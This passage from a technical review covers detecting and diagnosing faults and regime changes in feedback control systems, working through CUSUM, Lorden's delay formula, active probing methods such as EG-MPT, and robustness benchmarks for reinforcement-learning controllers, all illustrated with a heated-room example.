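The bias and the heat load differ in the first reading they affect, which the bias raises by the full 2 units and the load by 0.2. If the exact start time is known, a monitor can use that reading to tell them apart. With noise of standard deviation 1, it will still be wrong 18% of the time, and later readings can't correct the mistake. A technician's record of when the thermometer was moved would be more useful.

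A second, reliable thermometer also makes it possible to tell a higher heat load from a sensor bias, because the load raises both readings and the bias raises only one. BCOOLER's plant had such a pair in its chiller and main supply sensors. But two thermometers are not enough if either could be wrong and the load could have changed. If the first thermometer reads 2 units too high, the later readings are the same as if the second read 2 units too low and the heat load had risen by 0.2.

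An attacker who controls the only thermometer can send any readings. Fiore and colleagues study how to identify the regime during an attack, and they assume that the attacker can reach only some of the sensors.

### Feedback can hide a failing heater

A good controller can hide a change by compensating for it. Suppose cold weather gives d = −0.4, the input cannot exceed 1, and the controller raises its input until the room is back on target. Ignoring noise, it needs an input of 0.4/b. The last column of the table shows the error when a model that still assumes b = 1 predicts the next temperature from the current reading and input.

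| b | Input | Deviation from the set temperature | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | −0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −2 | −0.80 |

If b declines steadily from 1 to 0.2, the temperature stays on target for three-quarters of the decline. Someone who watches only the temperature will see nothing wrong until the heating reaches full power. The decline is visible much earlier in both the input and the prediction error, so the change is inferable from data rather than dormant.

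Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, note that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect, which makes the fault harder to detect. They tested three detection programs on a small laboratory helicopter under feedback control. The programs compare the helicopter's measurements with the predictions of a model that receives the same commands. All three responded when the researchers applied a sideways force, put a small weight on a propeller or put a heavy one on the main arm. These disturbances were sudden, whereas a slow loss of power would produce a much smaller prediction error at first.

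A prediction error doesn't show what caused it. An input of 0.8 keeps the room on target if b = 0.5 and d = −0.4, but also if b = 1 and d = −0.8. A record of the outdoor temperature would usually distinguish the two cases.

The room's fluctuations are another clue, provided they are small enough to keep the controller within its input limit. If the controller responds to a deviation x with −0.9x, the share of the deviation left after one step is 0.9 − 0.9b. This share rises from 0 to 0.45 as b falls from 1 to 0.5, so the room takes longer to recover from each disturbance. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes growing evidence that slower recovery can predict instability in very different feedback systems. It adds that the controller's own influence often makes it hard to tell from slower recovery alone exactly when control will fail.

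### Dormant actuator faults

When a controller compensates for a change, the compensation shows up in the input, but a change in an unused actuator leaves no trace there. For example, a robot's current task might not need a joint that its next task depends on. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies this problem in simulation.

In their model, each actuator has an effectiveness g, which is 1 when it is healthy. At most one actuator loses effectiveness, at an unknown time τ, and the controller learns its next task at a later time R. The loss in actuator i is dormant under the current policy π₀ if

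P(trajectory up to T | π₀, all healthy) = P(trajectory up to T | π₀, actuator i degraded)

for every T from τ to R − 1. Because the whole distribution is the same, no statistic from ordinary operation can reveal the fault. A sufficient condition is that the policy never reaches a combination of state and action in which the healthy and degraded plants behave differently. An actuator that multiplies its command by g meets this condition if the command is always zero. The room with its heating off is an example, with b in the role of g.

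A change can be hidden in practice without being exactly dormant. If the heating ran at a constant 0.01 units, halving b would shift the predicted temperature by 0.005 per step. With noise of standard deviation 1, it would take 40,000 readings, or about 139 days, just to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of that shift.

Nguyen and Huynh's method, EG-MPT, sends short test pulses to one actuator at a time. For each pulse, it predicts the response of a healthy actuator and of one with 35% effectiveness, then scores how far the actual response shifts from the healthy prediction towards the faulty one. It sorts the score into one of five bins and uses the bin to update, by Bayes' rule, the probability that each actuator is faulty. It then chooses the next pulse that is expected to most reduce the risk to future tasks per unit of cost.

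In the room, a one-unit pulse should raise the temperature by 1 unit if the heating is healthy and by 0.35 if it has the reference fault. A rise of 0.5 is 77% of the way from the first value to the second, which corresponds to g = 0.5. EG-MPT uses this finer estimate only if the bin is more likely with a fault in that actuator than without one. Without this condition, noise in a healthy actuator's response could produce a confident estimate of damage.

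After an alarm, EG-MPT can run more trials to refine its estimate, up to two in the standard setting. It then multiplies the actuator's commands by E[g]/E[g²], which minimises the expected squared error in the delivered action. If g is certainly 0.35, the factor is 2.86. If g is equally likely to be 0.35 or 1 (a healthy actuator), the factor is only 1.2. EG-MPT then predicts the score for each possible task and subtracts three standard deviations to get a lower bound. It uses the corrected controller if that bound is at least 0.85 out of 1, and otherwise uses the uncorrected one.

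The main tests used six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each robot at first used only one actuator, and in 80% of trials one of the unused actuators dropped to 35% effectiveness. EG-MPT could send an eight-step pulse every five rounds, and the next task arrived 15 to 35 rounds after the fault. That task was to reproduce the movement that a pulse to one healthy actuator would cause, so the tests did not involve walking or swimming. Nguyen and Huynh ran 250 trials per robot and compared EG-MPT with seven other ways of choosing pulses.

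| Robot | Actuators that could fail | Faults detected with random pulses | Best comparison method | EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |

Detection is easy with one or two candidates and hard with sixteen, partly because there is too little time to test all sixteen. In a separate test on four of the robots, EG-MPT detected 20% of faults when it had two chances to send a pulse, 48% with four and 69% with six.

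EG-MPT had the highest average score on four of the six robots, but these averages are a poor measure of the value of detection. On Humanoid, a method that detected none of the faults scored 0.9925, against 0.9922 for EG-MPT. The score is an average over sixteen equally likely tasks, only one of which needs the faulty actuator, so failing that task completely would lower the average by only about 0.06.

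The lower bounds should fail at most 10% of the time, but in a comparison on four robots the actual score fell below the bound 15.4% of the time. The failure rate was 26.7% on two simulated walking robots with fault sizes that were missing from the calibration data, even though EG-MPT fell back on the uncorrected controller in 64% of cases.

Nguyen and Huynh also tested eleven small plant models, including a building with several heating zones. The faulty actuator kept 20% or 50% of its effectiveness, so without correction the delivered action would differ from the intended 1 by 0.65 on average. EG-MPT reduced this error to 0.38 in the building. A simpler method that chooses pulses in the same way but doesn't reuse their amplitude reduced it to 0.39. Reusing the amplitude also helped little when faults were mild. In tests with a walking robot and a racing car, the two methods did equally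 well when the actuator kept 70% of its effectiveness.

Assuming a single fault is a serious restriction for a real plant, where one cause can damage several parts. Suppose a room has two heaters, and scale from the same water supply halves the effectiveness of both. Test pulses make each heater look faulty, but the model allows only one fault, so it might give each heater a 50% chance of being the faulty one. Both heaters then get a correction factor of 1.2 instead of the 2 they need, so each delivers only 60% of the intended heat. Nguyen and Huynh acknowledge that their results might not carry over to simultaneous faults. Their trials also start from saved simulator states, and nobody can restore a building to an earlier state before each test.

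### Is probing worth its cost?

Nguyen and Huynh apply a penalty of 0.01 for each step of probing, or 0.08 per pulse, where the maximum score is 1. On four robots, allowing one recovery trial after an alarm raised EG-MPT's score from 0.906 to 0.939, but allowing a second raised it only to 0.940. Regret also rose, from 0.699 with no trials to 0.741 with one and 0.793 with two, probably because it includes the penalty for the trials. Measured by regret, even one recovery trial was worse than none.

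Strengthening the pulses also has diminishing returns. On three robots, raising the amplitude from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced the average error in the estimated effectiveness from 0.26 to 0.19 and raised the score on tasks affected by the fault from 0.889 to 0.925. Raising the amplitude further to 0.35 reduced the error to 0.18 but raised the score by only 0.001.

The choice of input can matter more than the number of pulses. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) compares 196 constant inputs for detecting one fault. Some revealed it in one step, while others needed at least 42. If there is no noise and earlier data are available for every regime, a well-chosen sequence can identify the active regime in at most n + m steps, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of inputs. For the room, this limit is two steps. *Data-driven mode detection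 and stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (2023) notes that far fewer than n + m steps are usually enough. Since test inputs can destabilise a plant, *Using data informativity for online stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (2022) limits their size.

In a noisy room, gentler pulses take longer but don't reduce the total discomfort. Suppose the heating and cooling are off in mild weather, and the controller tests them with pairs of pulses, one of size p followed by one of −0.9p to cancel its effect. To estimate b to within 0.1, it needs about nine hours with p = 1 and almost ten days with p = 0.2. If b is 1, the pulses add about 55 to the total squared deviation in either case.

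Whether probing is worth that loss depends largely on how long the fault takes to fix. Suppose there is a 5% chance that b has halved, and the coming winter will bring a load of −0.4. If the heating has power to spare, the controller can correct its commands once it has learned the new b from ordinary operation. Even if it used the old rule for a whole day, the extra loss would be about 111, or 5.6 on average given the 5% chance, so it is better not to probe.

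Now suppose the load will be −0.8, the input cannot exceed 1, and a repair takes a week. With b = 0.5, the room will be 3 units too cold even at full power, and the loss over the week will be about 18,000. An early test that would allow a repair before the cold weather is worth running if the chance of a fault is above 0.3%.

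## How fast can a change be detected and its cause identified?

Test pulses and ordinary operation both provide evidence of a change one noisy reading at a time. If operators call a technician after the first odd reading, they will waste many visits on a healthy room, but waiting until they are certain may leave a weak heater unrepaired for days. Statisticians call the study of this trade-off sequential change detection.

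### The cumulative-sum test

The standard tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Suppose the room's heating runs at a steady u = 1 on a cold day, and the operators worry that b will fall from 1 to 0.5. They know all the other coefficients. After every step, the test goes through four stages:

1. It predicts the temperature using b = 1 and subtracts the prediction from the reading. The prediction error e averages 0 if the heating is healthy and −0.5 if it has lost half its power. Its standard deviation is 1 in both cases.
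2. It calculates the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable this error is with weak heating than with healthy heating. Here the ratio is −0.5e − 0.125. An error of −1.2 gives 0.475, which is evidence of a fault, and an error of 0.8 gives −0.525.
3. It adds the result to a running sum W, and sets W to zero if the sum is negative.
4. It raises an alarm if W reaches a threshold.

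The log-likelihood ratio averages −0.125 per step before the fault and 0.125 after it. Without the reset in stage 3, months of healthy operation would build up a large negative sum, which the evidence of a fault would first have to cancel.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows how much CUSUM's performance depends on its threshold. In a simulated example, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky, because detection would take nearly 250 observations on average if the CUSUM statistic were at zero when the change occurred.

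### Lorden's delay formula

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out the best possible trade-off. Let A be the average number of steps between false alarms, and let f₀ and f₁ be the distributions of the error before and after the change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ f₁(e) ln [f₁(e)/f₀(e)] de,

is the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change. For large A, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is about

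ln(A) / D,

and CUSUM achieves it. "Worst-case" here means the average delay for the least favourable time of change and the least favourable earlier readings. For CUSUM, that is a change that begins when W is zero.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains the formula intuitively. Each reading after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(A).

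Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain why the threshold is ln(A) in *Beyond boundaries*. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every step, with each test adding up the log-likelihood ratios from its own start. If nothing changes, each test has a probability of at most 1/A of ever reaching ln(A). Lorden proved that the first alarm from any of them then takes at least A steps on average.

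In the room, halving b shifts the average error by 0.5u, so D = (0.5u)²/2. The table uses A = 10,000 steps, or about 35 days.

| Input u | D | ln(A)/D | Average delay if the threshold gives exactly A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 74 steps (6 hours) | 49 steps (4 hours) |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 295 steps (a day) | 153 steps (13 hours) |
| 0 | 0 | never | never |

The delays in the last column are shorter because the formula is exact only in the limit of large A. A threshold of ln(A) = 9.2 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 steps between false alarms, but with u = 1 the true average is about 143,000. Lowering the threshold to 6.6 brings the average down to 10,000 and shortens the delay by a third.

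Making false alarms rarer adds little delay to detection. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it. At u = 1, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 steps, or an hour and a half, to the formula's delay. Weak evidence adds much more delay, since halving the input quadruples the delay.

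### The controller's actions affect the delay

D depends on the controller because the controller chooses the input. In *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out that the best policy for reward may not be the best for detecting a change. In their inventory example, a shop detects a change in demand fastest by always keeping its stock full, even if that isn't the most profitable policy.

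The same conflict arises in the room. With no heat load, the ordinary rule u = −0.9x varies the input enough to detect a halving of b in about 73 steps. The harsher rule u = −1.35x would cut this to 38, but it overshoots, which lowers the reward by 0.25 per step while the heating is working normally. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 steps, the harsher rule loses about 2,500 in reward before the fault and regains about 9 through earlier detection. The harsher rule would make sense only if an undetected fault were far more harmful than a slightly uncomfortable room.

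Detection time also depends on which signal is monitored. Chen and colleagues assume the controller doesn't know the plant's transition probabilities, so they run a version of CUSUM on the rewards. Under the rule u = −0.9x, halving b lowers the room's average reward from −1 to −1.25. If we treat successive rewards as independent, D is only 0.014, and detection takes about 670 steps, or more than two days. The prediction error is about nine times as informative because it takes the input into account.

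Alami and colleagues prove a similar limit for learners with a finite number of states. They control the probability of any false alarm before the change instead of the average time between false alarms. Their analysis, like that of MASTER, assumes that changes do not depend on the learner's behaviour.

### Where the formula breaks down

To use CUSUM, operators must specify the new regime in advance. If they design the test for a fall of 0.5 in b, but b falls by only 0.1, the log-likelihood ratio averages −0.075 at u = 1. The sum then tends to fall back to zero, and only an unusual run of noise will set off the alarm. With the threshold at 9.2, the alarm takes about 27 days on average. For a test designed for a fall of 0.1, the formula gives about six days.

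The usual remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio, which considers every possible starting time and, for each one, the size of change that best fits the errors since then. For the room at u = 1, the evidence for a change that began n steps ago is

(sum of the last n errors)² / 2n.

The test compares the largest of these values with a threshold. Xie and colleagues note that, except in special cases, such a test cannot just update one running sum. In practice, it has to limit its search to a recent window.

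The old regime may also be uncertain, particularly if the monitor uses a learned model. If that model overestimated b by 0.1 from the start, a healthy room would produce the same errors as a room whose b had fallen by 0.1. The 27 days would then be the average time between false alarms, less than the 35 days the threshold was meant to guarantee. For such cases, *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the detection delay that the operators require and minimising the frequency of false alarms.

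Slow drift has no single moment of change. If b falls by 0.001 per step, the test designed for a fall of 0.5 accumulates no net evidence until b has fallen by 0.25, which takes 250 steps. Without noise, the alarm would come after about 440 steps, when b had fallen by 0.44. Noise would bring it forward somewhat. Xie and colleagues describe extensions of CUSUM for changes that pass through several phases of unknown length, but a steady drift has no distinct phases.

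Correlated errors make false alarms more common, because a chance run of negative errors lasts longer. If each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the room's test at a threshold of 9.2 would raise a false alarm every few days instead of about every 16 months. The generalised CUSUM that Xie and colleagues describe compares each error with the value predicted from previous errors. This makes false alarms rare again but slows detection. Detecting a halving of b at u = 1 takes about 221 steps instead of 74, because correlated readings contain less new information.

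A controller that keeps adapting can compensate for a change before the monitor detects it. Suppose the monitor makes its predictions with the controller's estimate of b, and after b halves, the error in that estimate shrinks exponentially with a time constant of n steps. The sum of evidence grows as usual at first, but gains only about 0.038n on average before the improving predictions make it fall. With a time constant of 50 steps, the gain is 1.9, far below the threshold of 9.2. The time constant would have to be at least 240 steps for the average gain to reach the threshold.

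This is good for the room's temperature but bad for maintenance, because nobody learns that the heating is failing. Some designs hide faults on purpose. *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (2020) places an extra block between the controller and the plant to hide both faults and outside disturbances from the controller. Operators of an adaptive controller can still monitor the plant by keeping a fixed copy of the original model for comparison, or by setting an alarm on the estimate of b.

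### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, but operators also need to know which part changed and by how much. A constant input can't separate a weaker actuator from a lower heat load, because at u = 1 a fall of 0.5 in either b or d sets off the same alarm. If the controller alternates between one unit of heating and one unit of cooling, a weaker actuator leaves the room too cold after heating and too warm after cooling, while a lower heat load leaves it too cold after both. Alternating doesn't speed up the alarm, but it distinguishes the two causes with odds of 100 to 1 in about 18 steps on average.

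Several measurements can also help locate a fault. In Esna Ashari and Feron's helicopter experiments, a small weight changed the pitch but not the elevation. But one prediction error that clearly responded to a fault returned to normal once the helicopter settled, so a technician looking only at later data would have seen a different pattern.

Xie and colleagues describe methods that both detect a change and identify its cause when the possible new regimes form a finite list. Designers have to limit both the frequency of false alarms and the probability of naming the wrong cause. If the true cause isn't on the list, the method can only choose a wrong one.

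Estimating the size of a change takes longer than detecting it. After 74 steps at u = 1, the estimate of b still has a standard error of 0.12. A change also looks larger than it is when the alarm comes early, because only unusually large errors can trigger an early alarm. If the sum reaches 9.2 only 40 steps after it was last at zero, the errors must have averaged about −0.71, which suggests a fall of 0.71 when the true fall is 0.5. A controller that corrected its commands immediately would overcompensate. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (2023) develops a method for reconstructing actuator degradation from ordinary operation, whose estimate improves the longer the system runs.

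Even a correct diagnosis may not restore performance. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) tests a controller for the inverters that connect sources such as solar panels to a power grid. The controller detects and locates a fault, then switches to the closest of several prepared configurations. It handled a loss of actuator power at 100 seconds, but after another loss at 150 seconds the voltage settled at a lower level. When the load changed at 200 seconds, the voltage fell below 90% of its nominal value because the inverters no longer had enough capacity.

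### Faults and other drifts in wind turbines

Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, describe a monitoring system in which the right response to a change depends on its cause. The system uses neural networks to predict a turbine's power from wind speed, turbulence and air temperature, and treats a lasting gap between actual and predicted power as a possible fault. Engineers should update the model if the gap comes from a recalibrated sensor or a new component, but not if it comes from wear, which the system is meant to detect. Martinez and colleagues therefore reject models that update themselves continuously, because these would learn faults as normal behaviour.

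To find out what real drifts look like, Martinez and colleagues asked four experts to examine charts of prediction errors from 98 turbines over three years. The experts marked each period of drift and recorded its severity, its likely cause and their confidence. The team then ran ten standard change detectors on the same data and compared the alarms with the experts' labels.

| Detector | Share of labelled drifts it found | Share of its alarms that matched a label |
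|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 82% | 41% |
| STEPD | 82% | 26% |
| SeqDrift2 | 74% | 52% |
| Geometric moving average | 32% | 57% |

CUSUM found most of the labelled drifts, but more than half of its alarms matched none of them. Martinez and colleagues attribute the unmatched alarms to noise and other types of drift. Experts labelled the drifts by visual inspection, and the researchers had not yet checked the labels against maintenance records, so some unmatched alarms may have been real changes that the experts missed.

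The differences between detectors may also be less reliable than they appear. The published figures are all consistent with a total of 38 labelled drifts, of which CUSUM found 31 with 76 alarms. If so, it found three more drifts than SeqDrift2. The 45 unmatched alarms would also be quite rare if they came from all 98 turbines over three years, at about one per turbine every six and a half years.

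Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. Martinez and colleagues note that 1,000 turbines with ten models each would need 10,000 models. If each model raised one false alarm per 10,000 readings, operators would receive an average of one every ten minutes, the interval between readings. Reducing this to one a day across the fleet would increase the detection delay given by Lorden's formula by about 54%.

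None of the ten detectors is designed to distinguish a fault from a recalibration. The experts' labels could help train a system to do this, and Martinez and colleagues suggest that a drift's duration is critical for the distinction. But the duration is known only after the drift has ended, so a system that relies on it will be slow to report a lasting fault.

### A controller that infers change points

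A controller can account for the possibility of a change at every step instead of waiting for an alarm. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots, using a model that adds a learned correction to ordinary physics equations. Before deployment, it trains a neural network to turn the robot's state and action into a list of features, then freezes the network. During operation, it re-estimates only the weights on those features and tracks how uncertain the weights are.

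At each step, ARCADE considers two possibilities. If nothing has changed, it updates its weights as usual. If a change has occurred, it keeps the old weights as a starting point but treats them as much less certain, so new data can move them quickly. Let Λ be the probability of the latest reading if a change has occurred, divided by its probability if none has, and let π be the probability assigned to a change beforehand. The updated probability of a change is

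πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π).

ARCADE keeps a limited number of possible histories, each with its own change points and weights, and averages their predictions according to how well each history explains the data.

A single reading often provides little evidence of a change. Suppose ARCADE estimates b in the room with a standard error of 0.1, which rises to 1 if it assumes a change, and π is 5%. At u = 1, an error of −3 raises the probability of a change to 25%. An error of −0.5, which is the average after b has halved, lowers it to 4%. ARCADE can still detect the change if it keeps a history that includes the change on its list for long enough, because that history will gradually make better predictions.

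Yadav and colleagues compare ARCADE's squared prediction errors with those of the best weights chosen in hindsight, which may change up to κ times. They show that with ℓ features and T steps, the excess error is at most on the order of log T + κℓ log T. The proof does not show that the correct history always stays on the limited list of histories. It also assumes that the data keep exercising all the features, so it does not cover dormant changes. The bound applies only to prediction error, so it does not guarantee that the robot stays stable or that ARCADE detects a change within a given time.

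In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the researchers pushed the cart and made the cart and pole 10% lighter at known times. ARCADE's cumulative prediction error was 5.8, compared with 10.3 without change-point inference and 24.0 without any updating during operation.

They also flew a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in a figure of eight with a swinging load, which it dropped halfway through. The table gives the typical tracking error in metres for the easiest and hardest settings.

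| Controller | 75 g load at 0.5 m/s | 175 g load at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.086 | 0.269 |
| ARCADE without change-point inference | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| ARCADE | 0.054 | 0.120 |

In the hardest setting, change-point inference accounts for only about a tenth of the improvement over the fixed model. But these averages include long stretches without a sudden change, and ARCADE also settled fastest after the drop. A falling load is a large, abrupt change, so the flights don't show how well ARCADE would detect gradual wear. Yadav and colleagues warn that the frozen features may become less suitable during long deployments.

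### Early-warning signals

*Early warning signals for loss of control* describes a way to monitor a plant without a model of it. The method measures lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive readings, which rises when a system recovers more slowly from disturbances. The researchers trimmed the propeller blades of a small autonomous quadrotor and measured the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds in windows of 0.6 seconds. They analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, with 0%, 10% or 15% of one blade missing. The quadrotor consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions.

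Autocorrelation rose with damage. One rotor's median value from a randomly chosen damaged flight is higher than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, compared with 50% by chance. The increases are statistically significant, but they would not detect damage reliably from a single flight. If the values were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that only 5% of undamaged values exceeded would detect about 9% of values at 10% damage and 26% at 15%. Testing each rotor separately should work better, because this comparison included all four rotors and most of the increase occurred in the damaged one.

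The researchers calculated the signal after the flights, so they haven't shown how quickly a live alarm would respond or how often it would be wrong. The set of 247 flights also leaves out those that ended in a crash, which may have contained the clearest warnings. They acknowledge that the signal doesn't show what is causing the instability or how close it is, and that it needs a record of normal behaviour for comparison.

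Autocorrelation also doesn't always rise as a system nears instability. Suppose someone installs a heat pump that is twice as strong, so that b is 2, and the controller keeps using u = −0.9x. The room then overshoots by 90% at every step, as it did under the rule u = −1.8x. The room is close to instability, since its swings would keep growing if b exceeded 2.11, but its lag-1 autocorrelation has fallen from 0 to −0.9, so an alarm that responds only to a rise would not go off.

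## Does success under one kind of change carry over to another?

A controller that copes well with a weakening actuator may do badly when someone moves a sensor, just as an alarm that responds only to slower recovery misses a plant that overshoots. To test whether success carries over, researchers have to run the same controllers on the same plant and vary only one feature of the change. If the best controller under one change is the worst under another, success under the first is weak evidence of success under the second.

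Controller rankings are more useful than the size of a performance drop for judging whether success carries over. A shifted camera and a moving obstacle have no common unit, so a larger drop after one may only mean that it was the bigger change. But all the controllers in a ranking face the same change, so if two controllers swap places between rankings, the swap can't be explained this way.

### One altered component at a time

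Wibowo and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used three standard learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, to steer an agent across a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal. The agent could see only the cells around it. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO learn only from what the current policy has just done. After 250 of 400 episodes, the researchers changed only one of the five parts of the interaction. The methods kept learning, but none has a mechanism for detecting a change.

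All five changes were abrupt and lasting. The first moved the agent's starting point to a different edge of the grid, the second shifted its view by one cell in both directions, and the third made the obstacles start moving one cell per step. The fourth cut both the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1, and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. The fifth rounded the network outputs used to select actions.

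Before the change, DQN reached the goal in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. The table gives the average success rate over the 150 episodes after the change, along with the researchers' own score.

| Change | Success: DQN | Success: A2C | Success: PPO | Score: DQN | Score: A2C | Score: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted view (observation) | 44% | 56% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
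| Moving obstacles (transition) | 80% | 59% | 46% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| New starting edge (initial state) | 55% | 72% | 59% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Rounded outputs (executed action) | 87% | 82% | 81% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| New rewards (reward) | 75% | 63% | 68% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN did best with moving obstacles and worst with a shifted view, and PPO did the opposite. Each success rate is an average of only five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that the runs varied widely. But DQN and PPO differ by more than 30 percentage points in both cases, which exceeds two standard errors if the standard deviation between runs is below about 25 points.

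PPO looks more robust than it was because it was still improving when the change happened. Its success rate rose from 73% to 76% after the view shifted, but it would have risen further without the shift. All three methods did worse after every change than in control runs without one.

### The shift adaptation score

The score in the table is the shift adaptation score (SAS), which combines performance after a change with the speed of recovery. It uses a performance measure Z between 0 and 1, here the success rate over the latest 50 episodes. Z_pre and Z_post are the averages of Z before and after the change. Z_min is the lowest value after the change, and Z_end is the value at the end of an observation window of H episodes. The recovery time T runs from the change until Z reaches a chosen target after its low point. T is H if Z never gets there and zero if no recovery was needed. Then

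Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post)(1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post)

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − (Z_end − Z_min))(1 − Z_end)]

For DQN with moving obstacles, Z_pre was 0.958 and Z_post was 0.804, so Z_final was 0.829. Z_end was 0.912, which makes the numerator 0.870. The lowest value was 0.660 and recovery took 91 of the 150 episodes, so the denominator is 1.040. The result is 0.836, close to the 0.837 that the researchers got by averaging the scores of the five runs.

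The first formula raises a method's score if it did well before the change. After the view shifted, DQN succeeded in 44% of episodes and A2C in 56%, yet their Z_final values are almost identical (0.644 and 0.643) because DQN had done better before the shift. A separate problem is that the recovery target was 0.90 for every method, so PPO could count as recovered only by doing much better than it ever had before the change.

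Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact of each change separately from the SAS. But one episode can change a 50-episode average by at most 0.02, so this figure is a poor measure of how severe a change was. The largest drop, for DQN at the new starting edge, is exactly 0.02, which means DQN failed its first episode there in all five runs.

Some of the rankings depend on the measure. For the shifted view, the moving obstacles and the new starting edge, the methods rank in the same order by SAS, by success after the change and by the drop from the earlier level. For the new rewards, DQN ranks first and PPO last by SAS, but they swap places when ranked by the drop. With rounded outputs, PPO has the highest SAS but the lowest success rate.

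Few researchers have tested all five components. Wibowo and colleagues classified eleven published studies, chosen as illustrations, and found none that changed the observation or the executed action. Only one changed the reward, and six changed conditions only between training and testing. They treat a repainted scene as a new initial state and count only a change to the camera itself as a change in observation, which partly explains why they found no studies that changed the observation.

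### Noise at different points of the loop

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 simulated tasks that can disturb a controller's observations, actions or rewards, or its environment's dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues discuss its results for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a front and a back leg. Without noise, PPO's total reward per run was 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut it to 901 when added to the observations, but only to 3,790 when added to the actions. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the reward was 616 for observation noise and 3,072 for action noise.

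Sensor noise is much worse than actuator noise for the running robot, but not for every system. In the room from earlier, with the rule u = −0.9y, sensor noise with standard deviation σ adds 0.81σ² to the average squared deviation, while the same noise on the input adds σ², so actuator noise is slightly worse.

The reward results come from a different kind of test, in which the researchers added noise to the rewards during training and then evaluated PPO without it. This raised PPO's total to 6,812 with the lower noise level and 6,351 with the higher one. These gains don't show how PPO would respond if its rewards became noisy during operation.

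In published results for a simulated robot hand, one method did better than another after colour changes but worse after a camera change. The results come from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for controllers that work from camera images, and Wibowo and colleagues sort them by component. After large changes to the colours in the scene, the first method, PIE-G, succeeded 60% of the time and the second, SGQN, 32%. After a large change to the camera's position and angle, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

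The camera tests and the noise tests on observations and actions used fixed controllers in conditions that differed from their training. They tested a mismatch between training and operation rather than a change during operation. Their results are still relevant to the first moments after an abrupt change, before a controller has had time to learn.

### Size and notice in NS-Gym

NS-Gym, a simulator by Keplinger and colleagues, lets researchers vary the features of a change separately. A scheduler sets when a parameter changes, such as at every step, periodically or at random. An update function sets how it changes, such as by a fixed increment or by a random walk with a limited budget. The controller can get no notice, a flag that a parameter has changed, or both the flag and the size of the change. A controller that plans ahead can also get a copy of the current model, but never of future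 ones. Since the parameter updates do not depend on the state or the action, they cover only changes with a passive driver.

Keplinger and colleagues compared six methods. MCTS plans by simulating many action sequences, AlphaZero guides a similar search with a trained network, and DDQN uses a trained network to choose actions without searching. PA-MCTS, the policy-augmented search of Pettet and colleagues, combines search results with an old policy. RATS is the worst-case planner described earlier, and ADA-MCTS cautiously learns the new dynamics while it acts.

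The size and direction of a change can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the frozen lake, the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 until this probability changed without notice after its first move. When it rose to 0.8, DDQN reached the goal in 91% of runs and ADA-MCTS in 49%. When it fell to 0.4, DDQN reached the goal in 22% and ADA-MCTS in 67%.

An even simpler case uses two fixed pendulum controllers. Both were trained at a mass of 1 and received no information about the new mass. Rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

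| Pendulum mass | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | −153 | −148 |
| 1.5 | −236 | −197 |
| 2 | −321 | −677 |

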